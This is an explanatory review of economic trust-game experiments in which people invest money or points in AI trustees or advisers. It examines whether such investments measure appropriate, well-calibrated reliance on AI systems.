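# Do incentivized economic games measure appropriate human reliance on AI systems?

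## What do a trust game and appropriate reliance each mean?

The trust game, or investment game, is a laboratory experiment in which one person decides how much real money to give a stranger, who is free to keep it. Economists have used it since the 1990s to measure how much people trust one another. Researchers now also run it with a robot or an AI system in place of the stranger, and treat the amount given as a measure of trust in AI. In another line of research, people get advice from an AI system and decide whether to act on it. The goal there is appropriate reliance, which means using the system when that improves the outcome and not using it otherwise.

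### The game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the form of the game that later experimenters copied. Two players sit in separate rooms and never learn who the other is. Each starts with $10. One player, the investor, chooses how much of their $10, if any, to send to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples this amount. The trustee then decides how much of the tripled sum, if any, to return, and the game ends.

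If the investor sends *M* dollars and the trustee returns *R*, the investor ends with 10 − *M* + *R* and the trustee with 10 + 3*M* − *R*. For example, if the investor sends $5, the trustee receives $15. If the trustee then returns $7, the investor ends with $12 and the trustee with $18, whereas each would have had $10 if the investor had sent nothing.

Berg and colleagues had the players play only once and hid their choices even from the experimenter, to rule out the ordinary reasons for handing money to a stranger: a reputation to build over repeated dealings, a contract, or a threat of punishment. Nobody can reward or punish the trustee afterwards, so a trustee who cares only about money returns nothing. *The impact of financial histories on individuals and societies* (Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro, 2015), a replication of the experiment, calls this a dominant strategy, meaning that it is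 the trustee's best choice whatever the investor has sent. A selfish investor who works this out sends nothing and keeps the $10. The pair then leave with $20 between them, although they could have left with $40.

Schechter (2005), in *Traditional Trust Measurement and the Risk Confound*, reports that in practice only two of the 32 investors sent nothing, and only six of the 30 trustees who received money returned nothing. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online handbook entry on the experiment, five investors sent the whole $10, six sent $5, and two sent $1. The average was $5.16, and investors got back about 50 cents less than they sent on average. Trustees also varied widely. Of the 28 whose investors sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their investor had sent.

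Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, tested whether investors sent money because they had not thought the game through. They used a questionnaire to prompt players to reason strategically, and also changed how they presented the information. To their surprise, no version reduced the amount invested. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, later pooled 162 repetitions of the game, with more than 23,000 participants. They found that the amount sent depended on some details of procedure, including whether the investor faced a simulated counterpart, which matters for studies that use a machine as the trustee.

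### Why economists pay for answers

Researchers usually take the investment as a measure of the investor's trust and the amount returned as a measure of the trustee's trustworthiness. They can also ask people directly. Since 1972, the General Social Survey in the United States has asked whether most people can be trusted or one can't be too careful. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews criticisms of this question. The question is so general that respondents have to imagine their own situation. Its two answers are also not opposites, because one is about other people's honesty and the other is about one's own caution, so someone can think most people are honest and still be cautious.

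Survey respondents also have no money at stake, so they can easily present themselves as more trusting than they are. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, lists protection against this bias among the advantages of economic games. In an incentivized game, participants' real earnings depend on their choices, and the stakes do change behaviour. *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer) reports that people trust less often when the choice is only hypothetical. If players sent money to make a good impression, we would expect the opposite, but either way the unpaid version is a poor substitute for the paid one. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, explains that games also appeal to economists because an experimenter can vary the incentives and the information, and so separate what people believe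 from what they want.

Paying participants gives their choices real consequences, but it doesn't show why they made them. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment with college students in which only 36 percent of the 159 investors who sent any money expected to get back more than they had sent. The rest expected no profit, so they must have had some other motive.

### Trust, and acting on it

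The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organizations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. The paper distinguishes this willingness to take a risk from actually taking one. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extends the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose.

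Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a party deserve trust, which Mayer and colleagues divide into ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust often doesn't match trustworthiness. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that no model is so trustworthy that everybody will trust it, and that people frequently trust models that do not deserve it.

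The division also shows an awkward difference between the game and most uses of AI. Any trustee can send money back, so the investor's doubts are about goodwill and honesty. People's doubts about a program that looks for tumours are nearly all about its ability.

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or delegating a decision to it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but a person can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. For example, a doctor may trust a program that suggests diagnoses from chest X-rays, but not use it on a crowded night because she doesn't have time. Lee and See mention operators who likewise trust automation and intend to use it but lack the time. The doctor may also trust the program but trust her own reading of the X-ray more. In a study that Visser and colleagues cite, operators did not use automation when they trusted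 it less than they trusted themselves.

Even if she thinks the program is mediocre, she may still rely on it. The hospital's rules may require her to act on its warnings, or it may be three in the morning with no radiologist on duty, when a mediocre second opinion is better than none. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, also allows that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly.

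Experimental data support the doctor example. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2003 experiment in which participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The two were correlated at 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who only use questionnaires may wrongly predict that people will use a system, while researchers who only observe use may wrongly conclude that people trust it.

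### When reliance is appropriate

Whether reliance is appropriate depends on whether the program is right. If the program reports pneumonia in a patient who has none and the doctor goes along with it, that is over-reliance. If the patient does have pneumonia and she overrules the program, that is under-reliance. Reliance is appropriate when she avoids both.

Both failures predate AI. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. In a recent experiment with AI advice, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode the AI only 40.0 percent of the time when it was wrong. When the advice came with an explanation, the figure was 37.7 percent, a difference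 too small to distinguish from chance.

Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is, while discrimination is the ability to tell good output from bad, case by case. Suppose the doctor's program answers yes or no and is right in 90 cases out of 100. A colleague who always follows it makes ten errors, all of them over-reliance. Another colleague, who has heard the 90 percent figure, follows the program in a random 90 percent of cases. His overall rate of use matches the program's accuracy, but on average he rejects nine correct answers and accepts nine wrong ones, for a total of 18 errors. To make fewer than ten errors, a doctor must be able to spot some of the wrong answers.

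Suppose the colleague who always says yes can't tell the program's good answers from its bad ones and would do worse alone. Following it every time then gives his patients the best results he can offer. Raees and Papangelis would still not call this appropriate reliance, because he is merely complying. We would judge him more favorably under a definition based on outcomes. Under either definition, we have to know when the program was right before we can judge him.

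### Three tests of a measure

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. Trust can't be observed directly, as height can, so the evidence for any measure of it has to be indirect. The measure should agree with other measures of trust, should not vary with things other than trust, and should predict what people do outside the test.

The trust game has a mixed record of agreeing with survey measures of trust. In *Homo Economicus Belief Inhibits Trust*, participants who had read about *homo economicus*, the purely self-interested person of economic theory, scored lower on a trust survey than a control group and also invested less, 5.02 on average against 6.84. Survey scores and game scores correlated at 0.39, which the paper takes as a sign that both can measure the same variable. That reading is generous, since the correlation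 leaves about 85 percent of the variation unshared. Other results in the review by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi are less favourable. In one well-known study, answers to general survey questions about trust did not predict how much investors sent, though answers to the General Social Survey question correlated with how much trustees returned. Studies of representative samples in Germany and the Netherlands did find a link between survey answers and investment, especially for questions about people's past trusting behaviour.

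Keeping other influences out of a measure of trust is harder. Schechter had 188 villagers in rural Paraguay play the trust game and also a gamble with similar stakes, in which a die replaced the trustee and no trust was needed. The villagers who bet more in the gamble also sent more in the trust game, and an apparent gap in trust between men and women lost its statistical significance once she took the bets into account. Appetite for risk is therefore a confound, another cause of how much people send that researchers can mistake for trust.

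Schechter cites a study by the economist Dean Karlan that linked play in the trust game to behaviour outside the laboratory. Microfinance borrowers in Peru who sent more in the game were more likely to default on their loans, and they saved less. Repaying a loan is closer to trustworthiness than to trust, so this doesn't clearly show that the game fails to measure trust. Still, the pattern is odd if sending more indicates trust, and Karlan's explanation was that these borrowers might simply be more willing to take risks.

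### From money to appropriate reliance

Treating an investment in an AI trustee as a sign of appropriate reliance means inferring trust from the money sent, reliance from trust, and appropriate reliance from reliance, and each inference needs its own evidence.

Researchers often assume that the money people transfer measures their trust. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, equates the amount transferred with trust behaviour. To justify this assumption, researchers would have to show that investments rise and fall with what people expect of the machine, after accounting for their willingness to take risks, their generosity and their guesses about what the experimenter hopes to see. Testing the link from trust to reliance requires a different study, in which the same people can take the machine's advice or hand it a decision, under the ordinary pressures of time,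 rules and self-confidence that made the doctor's conduct differ from her trust.

Irlenbusch states explicitly that calibration cannot be inferred from use or delegation alone, and that the behaviour must be compared with evidence of how trustworthy the system is. In a trust game, an investor who sends $10 to a program that returns nothing has relied on it too much. If the program returns half of the $30, sending the $10 was appropriate, and an investor who kept $8 of it relied too little.

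## How are trust games played with AI, and what do people do?

Most research on trust in AI relies on questionnaires, though several teams have now run trust games with AI. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) suggests that few researchers have used the game because they assume AI has no intentions. On that view a program can't betray anyone, but an investor can still lose money to it.

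### Trustee or adviser

Experiments called trust games give the AI one of two roles. As a trustee, the AI receives money and decides how much to return. As an adviser, it recommends an investment, and the result depends on how that investment performs. Participants may doubt the AI's goodwill when it is a trustee and its ability when it is an adviser, like the doctor's X-ray program.

*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) describes its task as an investment/trust game, but the AI in it is an adviser. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 132 students made seven rounds of investments in NFTs, digital tokens representing works of art. In each round they received 100 virtual coins, along with analysis and suggestions from a chatbot called Tobi, and decided for themselves how many coins to invest. A research assistant in a nearby room was actually typing Tobi's messages, and the experimenters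 had fixed the results in advance, with losses in rounds 4 and 6. Tobi spoke to about half of the students like a friend and to the rest like a servant, calling them "master".

Students invested more with Tobi the friend than with Tobi the servant, 76.00 coins against 65.72 in the first round and 82.40 against 69.20 in the second. They also rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10 after each result, and in those two rounds both versions got similar ratings. Losing money in round 4 affected the ratings more than the investments. The average rating fell to 6.18 from 8.23 a round earlier, while the average investment fell only from 76.25 coins to 70.95.

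The paper treats the coins as behavioural trust and the ratings as affective trust, but the payment scheme may explain some of the gap between them. Students received 50 yuan or course credit regardless of how they invested, and the experimenters promised a further prize to the five best players. A prize for the top few encourages bold investing, because finishing sixth earns no more than finishing last. The paper itself suggests that students invested more in the final round, 79.33 coins on average, because they were going all in.

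Appropriate reliance would have meant investing less in the two losing rounds, but students invested about 75 coins on average in those rounds and about 74 in rounds 1, 2, 5 and 7. If nothing in Tobi's advice signaled the losses, students had no way to anticipate them, and the amounts they invested don't show whether they could tell good advice from bad.

### A robot that copies human trustees

Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, had a machine play the trustee in some games. They recruited 387 participants, mostly undergraduates, and paid each $7 plus their earnings from the game. Every investor started with $10, as in the original game. Eighty-five investors played with a human trustee, and another 71 played with a computer program that the instructions called a robot. The remaining 73 also played with the program, but any money it didn't return went to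 another participant, who made no decisions.

If an investor sent $5, for example, the program returned an amount picked at random from those that human trustees had returned to investors who sent $5. The experimenters explained this rule, read the instructions aloud and quizzed participants on them. Investors therefore had the same odds with the program as with a human trustee, and the explanation had in effect told them so.

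Investors sent an average of $6.01 to the human, $6.11 to the robot playing alone and $6.18 to the robot playing for a person. The medians were $6.50, $6 and $6. Investors seemed a little more likely to send everything or nothing to the human (32 and 13 percent) than to the robot playing alone (24 and 7 percent) or the robot playing for a person (19 and 5 percent). None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups were fairly small and investments varied a lot, so the true averages for the human and the lone robot could still differ by about a dollar in either direction.

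Investors who sent money roughly broke even in all three versions. On average, they gained 17 cents with the human trustee, lost 23 cents with the robot playing alone, and gained 43 cents with the robot playing for a person.

After the game, participants rated how strongly they felt various emotions. Contentment rose and frustration fell as earnings increased, whoever the trustee was. But the link between sending less and feeling guiltier depended on the trustee. It was strongest with a human (a standardized coefficient of −0.54, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), weaker when the robot played for a person (−0.32), and almost absent when the robot played alone (−0.004). Investors also felt more grateful to a human than to either robot after good returns, and angrier at a human after poor ones.

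Investors sent similar amounts but felt differently about it. Schniter and colleagues suggest that these feelings could matter if people play again. For example, someone who is less angry with a robot might give it another chance after a poor return. A game with a single investment wouldn't show this effect.

Schniter and colleagues had predicted equal investments because every version let investors earn money and learn how trustworthy other people were. The second motive makes sense only because the robot copied people, so investors who played with it were indirectly betting on the behaviour of human trustees. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't penalize a trustee much merely for being a machine when they know it will behave as people do. It doesn't show how much they would entrust to a machine that follows its own policy.

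### A more humanlike chatbot

Many researchers worry that chatbots that seem human will attract trust they don't deserve. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in the second of two experiments in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human. The 2,400 participants, in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food.

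The researchers varied the chatbot's design and its manner separately. Some participants saw a human emoji and a name such as Alex, and got informal replies at uneven speeds. Others saw a robot emoji and got quick, neutral replies. The researchers instructed the model either to be warm and ask friendly questions or to keep to facts. Participants then played one round of the trust game with the chatbot as trustee, starting with 100 points that they could exchange for money.

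Participants rated the most humanlike version 0.386 higher for humanlikeness than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale. They also sent it more messages, but they didn't entrust it with more points. The difference in investment was d = 0.002, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small.

A study can miss a difference because it has too few participants, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen size. The tests ruled out differences of 0.2 or more. In a separate Bayesian analysis, the data were at least 11.9 times as likely if the versions attracted equal investments as if they didn't. For the pooled sample, this is much stronger evidence of no difference than Schniter and colleagues had for their robots.

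The results for individual countries are less certain because only about 100 people per country used each version. In Brazil, the humanlike designs increased the trust people reported in the survey. In Japan, reported trust fell when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the warm manner. The researchers treat these national results as exploratory. They had prepared an analysis plan in advance, but an upload problem kept them from registering it before collecting the data.

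A more humanlike chatbot attracted no more money. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that participants didn't think it was any more competent or intelligent, so they may have seen no new reason to trust it. The instructions may also explain the result. The researchers told participants that the AI was motivated to maximize its own points and that its decision-making process was unknown. An investor who wanted to earn money and believed the first statement should have sent nothing, however humanlike the chatbot was, and a friendly conversation about food gives little reason to doubt that statement. The warning may therefore have left little room for the chatbot's design to affect how much people sent. Testing this would require repeating the experiment without the warning.

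Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that humanlike design didn't produce the feared over-trust in ordinary conversations. The investments support only the narrower claim that the design didn't increase trust. If the chatbot kept everything, everyone who sent it points trusted it too much, including those who saw the robot emoji.

### What the machine wants, and what it does

A sentence about the trustee's aims can considerably change how much people invest. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026), 400 US residents played one round of the game with a trustee described as either a human or an AI agent. Some participants read that the trustee was a "partner" who wanted what was best for them, while others read that it was an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. The description also rated the trustee's skill at the game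 as 1/10 or 10/10.

Participants sent the AI agent an average of 6.32 of their 10 tokens when told it wanted what was best for them, and 3.47 when told it wanted what was best for itself. A human described in the same two ways received 6.31 and 4.85. Overall the AI received less than the human, 4.89 against 5.58, and the selfish versions account for the whole difference. The stakes were tiny, since ten tokens were worth ten pence, and the words "partner" and "opponent" may have had their own effect. Still, the gap between the two AI descriptions is far larger than any effect Schimmelpfennig and colleagues produced with names, emojis and a warm manner.

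Participants sent more to trustees rated as skilled than to those rated as unskilled (5.56 tokens against 4.89), and there was no sign that this depended on the trustee's aims. This is odd, because a selfish trustee who is good at the game keeps the money, so skill ought to make participants more cautious when the trustee is selfish. Perhaps they took a high skill rating as a recommendation.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that people trusted an AI trustee less than a human one, even though the AI was not described as selfish. Investors had 5 units of experimental money and could send 2 units or nothing. In some cases ChatGPT made the trustee's decision for another participant, who kept the earnings. When investors knew who would decide, 74 percent trusted a human and 62 percent trusted ChatGPT.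 When they didn't know, they behaved much as they did with humans.

This looks inconsistent with the equal investments that Schniter and colleagues found, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Schniter's investors knew that the robot would copy people. Dvorak and colleagues gave participants information about ChatGPT and examples of its output on unrelated tasks, so investors had to guess how it would handle money. Each of them also made one decision for a human trustee and another for ChatGPT, which invites comparison between the two, whereas Schniter's investors met only one kind of trustee.

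Dvorak and colleagues relate their findings to algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. In the trust game, however, the reluctance was reasonable, because ChatGPT showed little trustworthiness as a trustee and investors could expect to earn less when it randomly took over the decision. Given what ChatGPT returned, trusting it less often than a human (62 percent versus 74 percent) looks like the better judgment, though from the percentages alone we might have diagnosed under-reliance. The study used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, so we can infer little about how a current model would play.

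### People as the trustees

In some games between people and machines, the machine sends the money. *In bot we trust?* (Upadhyaya and Galizzi, 2023) reports a game with 539 online participants. Each was told that another player, either a human or a bot, had given up a safe outcome of 30 credits for each player in order to trust them. The participant could then choose 70 credits each, or take 100 and leave the other player with nothing. Of those who thought they were facing a human, 58 percent chose the equal split, compared with 42 percent of those who thought they were facing a bot.

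These figures measure reciprocity, the willingness to repay trust, rather than trust in bots as the paper's title suggests. The participants moved last, so the other player could not make them worse off. They reciprocated less with bots than with humans. At a reciprocity rate of 42 percent, a bot that invests would earn 29.4 credits on average, slightly less than the 30 it gives up, compared with 40.6 for a human investor.

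Participants' general attitudes to AI didn't predict whether they repaid its trust. Upadhyaya and Galizzi suggest that people who don't particularly dislike AI may still exploit it given the chance. They acknowledge that their procedure was complicated and may have confused some participants about the payoffs. They also didn't say whether the bot earned anything, which affects how generously people treat a machine.

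They modelled their game on earlier work by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, in which people played both roles. They report that people in that work trusted an AI player about as much as a human one, but exploited it more when it trusted them. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the American participants with 600 people in Japan, using the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose without knowing the other's choice. Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. Americans felt bad about exploiting humans but not about exploiting machines, whereas people in Japan felt much the same about both.

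Karpus and colleagues interpret cooperation in these games as a sign of trust, because cooperating usually means giving something up while expecting others to do the same. This interpretation fits the investor, but not a trustee who already knows that the investor has cooperated. Low cooperation with AI can therefore mean that people doubt the machine or that they don't mind cheating it, and only the investor's decisions can be evidence of doubt.

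### Points that stand for work

Investors can also stake something other than money. Herse, Vitale and colleagues (2021), in *Using trust to determine user decision making and task outcome*, wanted a behavioural measure of trust that could help researchers prevent over-reliance and under-use when people later work with a machine. Participants start with 10 points and know that they will have to classify a set of images afterwards. Each point they hold at the end removes one image from the set. They can invest some of their points in an artificial assistant called Assisto, under the usual rules.

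In *Adapted trust game*, an entry in an online library of trust experiments, YangLu classes the risk as financial because participants lose time if they lose the game. Time is a sensible stake because people often use AI to avoid work, and a poor decision to rely on it often leaves them with more. But having ten fewer images to classify means more to participants who are bored or in a hurry. Participants are also still deciding whether Assisto will share its points. They don't have to judge whether it can classify an image correctly, which they would need to know if it later offered to help with the images.

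### What players know about the machine

Experimenters can choose how much detail to give about the trustee. In the simplest format that *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* mentions, a player decides how much to give to an opponent described in the instructions. Players can also learn from experience, as in *AI与人谁更可信?* (roughly, "AI or people: who is more trustworthy?"), where 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six trustees.

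In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, the investor can take a safe 5 euros or trust a trustee, which is a humanoid robot, a computer in a box or a person. If the trustee cooperates, the investor gets 12 euros with a probability of five in six, and otherwise nothing. If the trustee doesn't cooperate, the investor always gets nothing. An investor who gets nothing therefore can't tell whether the trustee failed to cooperate or cooperated and the investor was unlucky. Similarly, people who get a wrong answer from an AI system often can't tell whether it was a rare slip or a sign of something worse.

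Experimenters can also measure how the AI plays. *Do people trust generative AI, and is it trustworthy?*, a 2024 preregistration, describes experiments in which people decide how much of $10 to send to ChatGPT, which is told to play as a rational person, told to play as a fair person, or given neither instruction. The researchers then repeatedly send $10 themselves to several versions of ChatGPT and record how much each returns.

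In most of the other experiments, investors had to rely on what the instructions stated or implied about the machine. Sending 6 units to a machine that copies people involves a different judgment from sending 6 units to a machine whose goal is to keep the units. The table compares what players knew about the machine's decision rule, aims and earnings.

| Experiment | Machine's job | Rule | Aims | Earnings |
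|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schniter and colleagues, robot alone | Trustee | Random draw from people's past returns on the same amount | None beyond following the rule | No person receives them |
| Schniter and colleagues, robot playing for a person | Trustee | Same random draw | None beyond following the rule | Go to a participant who makes no decisions |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Trustee | Unknown | Maximize its own points | The AI's own points |
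| Samson and Zaleskiewicz | Trustee | Free choice of how much to return | Either the player's good or its own | Whatever it doesn't return |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Trustee, among other roles | ChatGPT's decision, with examples of its output on unrelated tasks | In some versions, to follow the other participant's preferences | Go to that participant |
| Karpus and colleagues | Investor or trustee | In development to reason similarly to humans | No particular aim | Points for each player |
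| Upadhyaya and Galizzi | Investor | Had already chosen to trust the player | No particular aim | No information |
| Herse and colleagues | Trustee | Returns anything from nothing to its whole total | Presented as an assistant | Points, which spare the player work if returned |
| *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* | Adviser | An advanced investment algorithm, according to the cover story | Maximize gains from NFT art | Investment gains count for the player |

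## What is the right amount to entrust to an AI?

An investor who sends $8 to a machine entrusts more to it than one who sends $4, but the amount the machine returns determines which investor judged it more accurately. For any given return, we can use the rules of the game to calculate the best amount to send.

### The break-even point

Suppose the investor starts with *E* and sends *x*. The experimenter triples *x*, and the trustee returns a share *s* of the tripled sum, so the investor gets back 3*sx*. She ends with

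*E* − *x* + 3*sx* = *E* + *x*(3*s* − 1).

If *s* is one third, the investor gets back exactly what she sent, so the amount she sends doesn't change what she ends with. If the trustee returns 40 percent, every dollar sent comes back as $1.20, so an investor who sends all $10 ends with $12. At 30 percent, every dollar comes back as 90 cents, and she ends with $9.

The investor doesn't know *s* when she decides, but if she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average earnings, she can use the share she expects to get back. She should send everything if she expects more than a third and nothing if she expects less. Suppose she thinks a chatbot is equally likely to keep everything and to return three quarters of the money. Her expected share is 37.5 percent, so she should send all $10, for an average of $11.25, despite an even chance of losing it all. Someone who dislikes risk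 might hold some money back even when she expects to gain on average.

Under this rule, sending only part of the money is right only if the expected share is exactly one third, in which case any amount is equally good. Yet about two thirds of the investors who played with the lone robot in the experiment by Schniter and colleagues sent only part of their money. We can't infer how much they expected back from the size of their investments, because under the rule someone who expects 35 percent and someone who expects 95 percent should both send $10.

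*Trust, Values and False Consensus* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2012) avoided this problem by changing the payoffs. Instead of tripling the money, it gave the trustee about eight times the square root of the amount sent, so 1 euro became 8, 4 became 16 and 9 became 24. The first euros grow much more than the later ones. Apart from a small fixed fee for sending anything, the investor ends with *E* − *x* + 8*s*√*x*, which is highest when *x* = 16*s*². She should send 1 euro if she expects 25 percent back, 4 euros if she expects 50 percent, and 9 euros if she expects 75 percent.

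In Rome, 122 students played this version online and then estimated how much trustees would return. Students whose estimates were within ten percentage points of the truth on average earned about 18 percent more than those who underestimated trustees. Those who overestimated trustees earned about as little as the underestimators. But errors in these estimates explained only about 5 percent of the variation in earnings, so one investor's winnings in one game are a poor measure of how well she judged the trustee.

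The same economists found a similar pattern in household incomes. *The Right Amount of Trust* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2009) used a survey in which more than 100,000 people, mostly Europeans, rated how far others can be trusted from 0 to 10. Income peaked at a rating of about 7. It was 14 percent lower at 0 and 7.3 percent lower at 10. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because trusting and wary people differ in many other ways, although the paper corrects for several of them.

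The paper also models an investor who meets some partners who are honest and some who cheat. Her average income is highest when the proportion of honest partners she expects matches the real one, so someone who deals with more honest people should entrust more to them. By the same reasoning, the right amount to entrust to an AI depends on how that particular AI behaves.

### A robot that returned 32 percent

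Of the lone robot's 71 investors, 66 sent money. On average, they sent about $6.57 and got back 23 cents less. The robot therefore returned about 32 percent of the tripled sum, just under the one third that investors needed to break even. The average investment across all 71 players, $6.11, was slightly unprofitable, and a risk-neutral investor who had known the return rate would have sent nothing.

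This doesn't show that the investors trusted the robot too much. They knew that it copied people, but not how much those people had returned. Each investor made a single decision before seeing any result, and nothing in the instructions suggested that the robot would return a little less than a third rather than a little more. Someone who guessed that it would return 35 percent and sent all $10 made a sensible decision given what she knew.

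The 32 percent is also uncertain. Results varied so much between investors that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $1.10 to a gain of about 60 cents. By the same calculation, the human trustees returned 34 percent and the robot playing for a person returned nearly 36 percent. Both robots copied the human trustees, so luck probably explains much of the difference. Yet if we treated these figures as exact, we would tell investors to send $10 to the human and nothing to the lone robot.

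This problem is likely to recur, because people often return about a third of the tripled money. In the original trust game, trustees returned roughly 30 percent. In another experiment by Butler and colleagues, which used the usual tripling, first-time student trustees were willing to return 32 percent on average. A machine that copies people will therefore often return close to the break-even share, where a tiny change in the return reverses the recommended investment.

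One remedy is to measure how much a mistake worsens the result. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for studies of AI advice. In an extreme case it describes, neither the person nor the AI has any useful information. Following the AI always, never or half the time then gives equally bad results, so it would be misleading to criticize someone for choosing the wrong rate. The lone robot's investors put in $6.11 on average when the recommended investment was zero, but they finished with $9.79 instead of $10. The 21-cent loss describes their mistake, if they made one, much better than the $6.11 gap.

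### A standard for how much trust is due

Schniter and colleagues say researchers agree little on how much trust in autonomous systems is appropriate. Without a standard, researchers can't treat a larger investment as a better one. Suppose people send $7 to one version of a chatbot and $5 to another, and both versions return the same share of the tripled sum. The people who sent $7 earn more if that share is half, but lose more if it is a fifth.

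If the experimenters neither set nor measured the chatbot's returns, they can't tell which group did better. Even if they measured the returns, players with no evidence about them could only guess. A game with one investment and an undisclosed return rule therefore has no correct answer to score the players' judgement against.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) makes a similar criticism of studies that test explanations of AI systems. Most of these studies ask participants to rate their trust and count an increase as a success, even though a good explanation of a poor model should reduce trust in that model. Miller calls trust warranted if the system deserves it and unwarranted otherwise, and divides distrust the same way. Researchers who measure only how much people trust a system can't tell whether that trust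 is warranted.

According to Miller, a better test must give participants a task with a measurable outcome, a risk they know about and, if it is to measure behaviour, a choice about whether to rely on the machine. The experimenters must also vary how trustworthy the machine is, and know or estimate each level. A trust game easily meets the first three requirements, because the investor can lose real money and is free to keep it. Miller sets the game aside as a measure of trust between people, although Schniter and colleagues had already used it with a robot. Most versions with AI don't meet the last requirement, because their designers didn't vary how much the machine returned.

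In Miller's account, trust is warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it, so knowing how trustworthy one machine is would not be enough to tell whether an investor's trust in it is warranted. An investor who sends $10 to every trustee will be right about all the good ones by accident, and we can discover this only by giving her a bad one. Researchers who study AI advice can create a worse adviser by adding random errors to a program's answers. In a trust game, they can simply lower the share that the machine returns or the chance that it returns anything.

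Investors also need a chance to learn, because they may base their first expectations mostly on how they would behave themselves. In the tripling experiment by Butler and colleagues, 124 students played up to twelve rounds, with new partners and sometimes new roles. How much a student was initially willing to return explained 59 percent of the variation in what students expected others to return during the first three rounds, and still explained 25 percent in rounds 10 to 12. Psychologists use the term "false consensus" for this tendency to assume that others are like oneself. If people do something similar with a machine, their first investment may reflect their own traits more than the machine's.

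### Twenty rounds with each trustee

In a repeated game, experimenters can set the return rate and let participants learn it. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) reports on the 20-round study with six trustees that the previous section mentioned under its Chinese title. The experimenters labelled some trustees human and others AI, but a program controlled all six, and each repaid investments with a fixed probability of 25, 50 or 75 percent. Participants had to learn these rates from the results.

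When a trustee either repays or keeps everything, how often the trustee must repay for the investor to break even depends on the size of the repayment. If the experimenter triples the stake and a trustee who repays returns half of the total, the investor gets back 1.5 times her stake. She then needs the trustee to repay more than two thirds of the time to profit, so only the trustee who repays 75 percent of the time is worth investing in. A trustee who repaid only 25 percent of the time would cost her a quarter of her stake on average, even if each repayment were the whole tripled sum.

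A good investor should end up investing much more in the best trustees than in the worst. She may still invest in a bad trustee in the early rounds, because if she keeps her money she doesn't find out what the trustee would have done.

Participants initially invested equally often in humans and AI, but over the 20 rounds they came to invest more often in AI. Investment in supposed humans fell more steeply when the trustee repaid less often, while the return rate had no significant effect on how investment in AI changed over time. Tan and colleagues also estimated that if the game continued indefinitely, investment would settle at a higher level for AI than for supposed humans, whatever the return rate.

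If investment in AI followed the same course at every return rate, it can't have been appropriate for both a trustee that repays one time in four and one that repays three times in four. The result doesn't quite prove that it did, because the return rate may have had an effect too small for the study to detect. The finding also concerns the change in investment over time, so participants may still have invested somewhat less throughout in the AI that repaid least often. But the effect of the return rate differed significantly between human and AI trustees, which suggests that participants learned less about the AI than about humans from the same kind of evidence.

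The difference arose mainly after losses. Participants were less likely to stop investing after losing money to an AI than after losing it to a human, but they behaved similarly towards both after a gain. Tan and colleagues fitted a learning model to these choices, a type of model in which a player keeps a running estimate of what an investment is worth and moves it part of the way towards each new result. Participants adjusted their estimates less after bad results from AI than after bad results from humans, while their adjustments after good results did not differ significantly.

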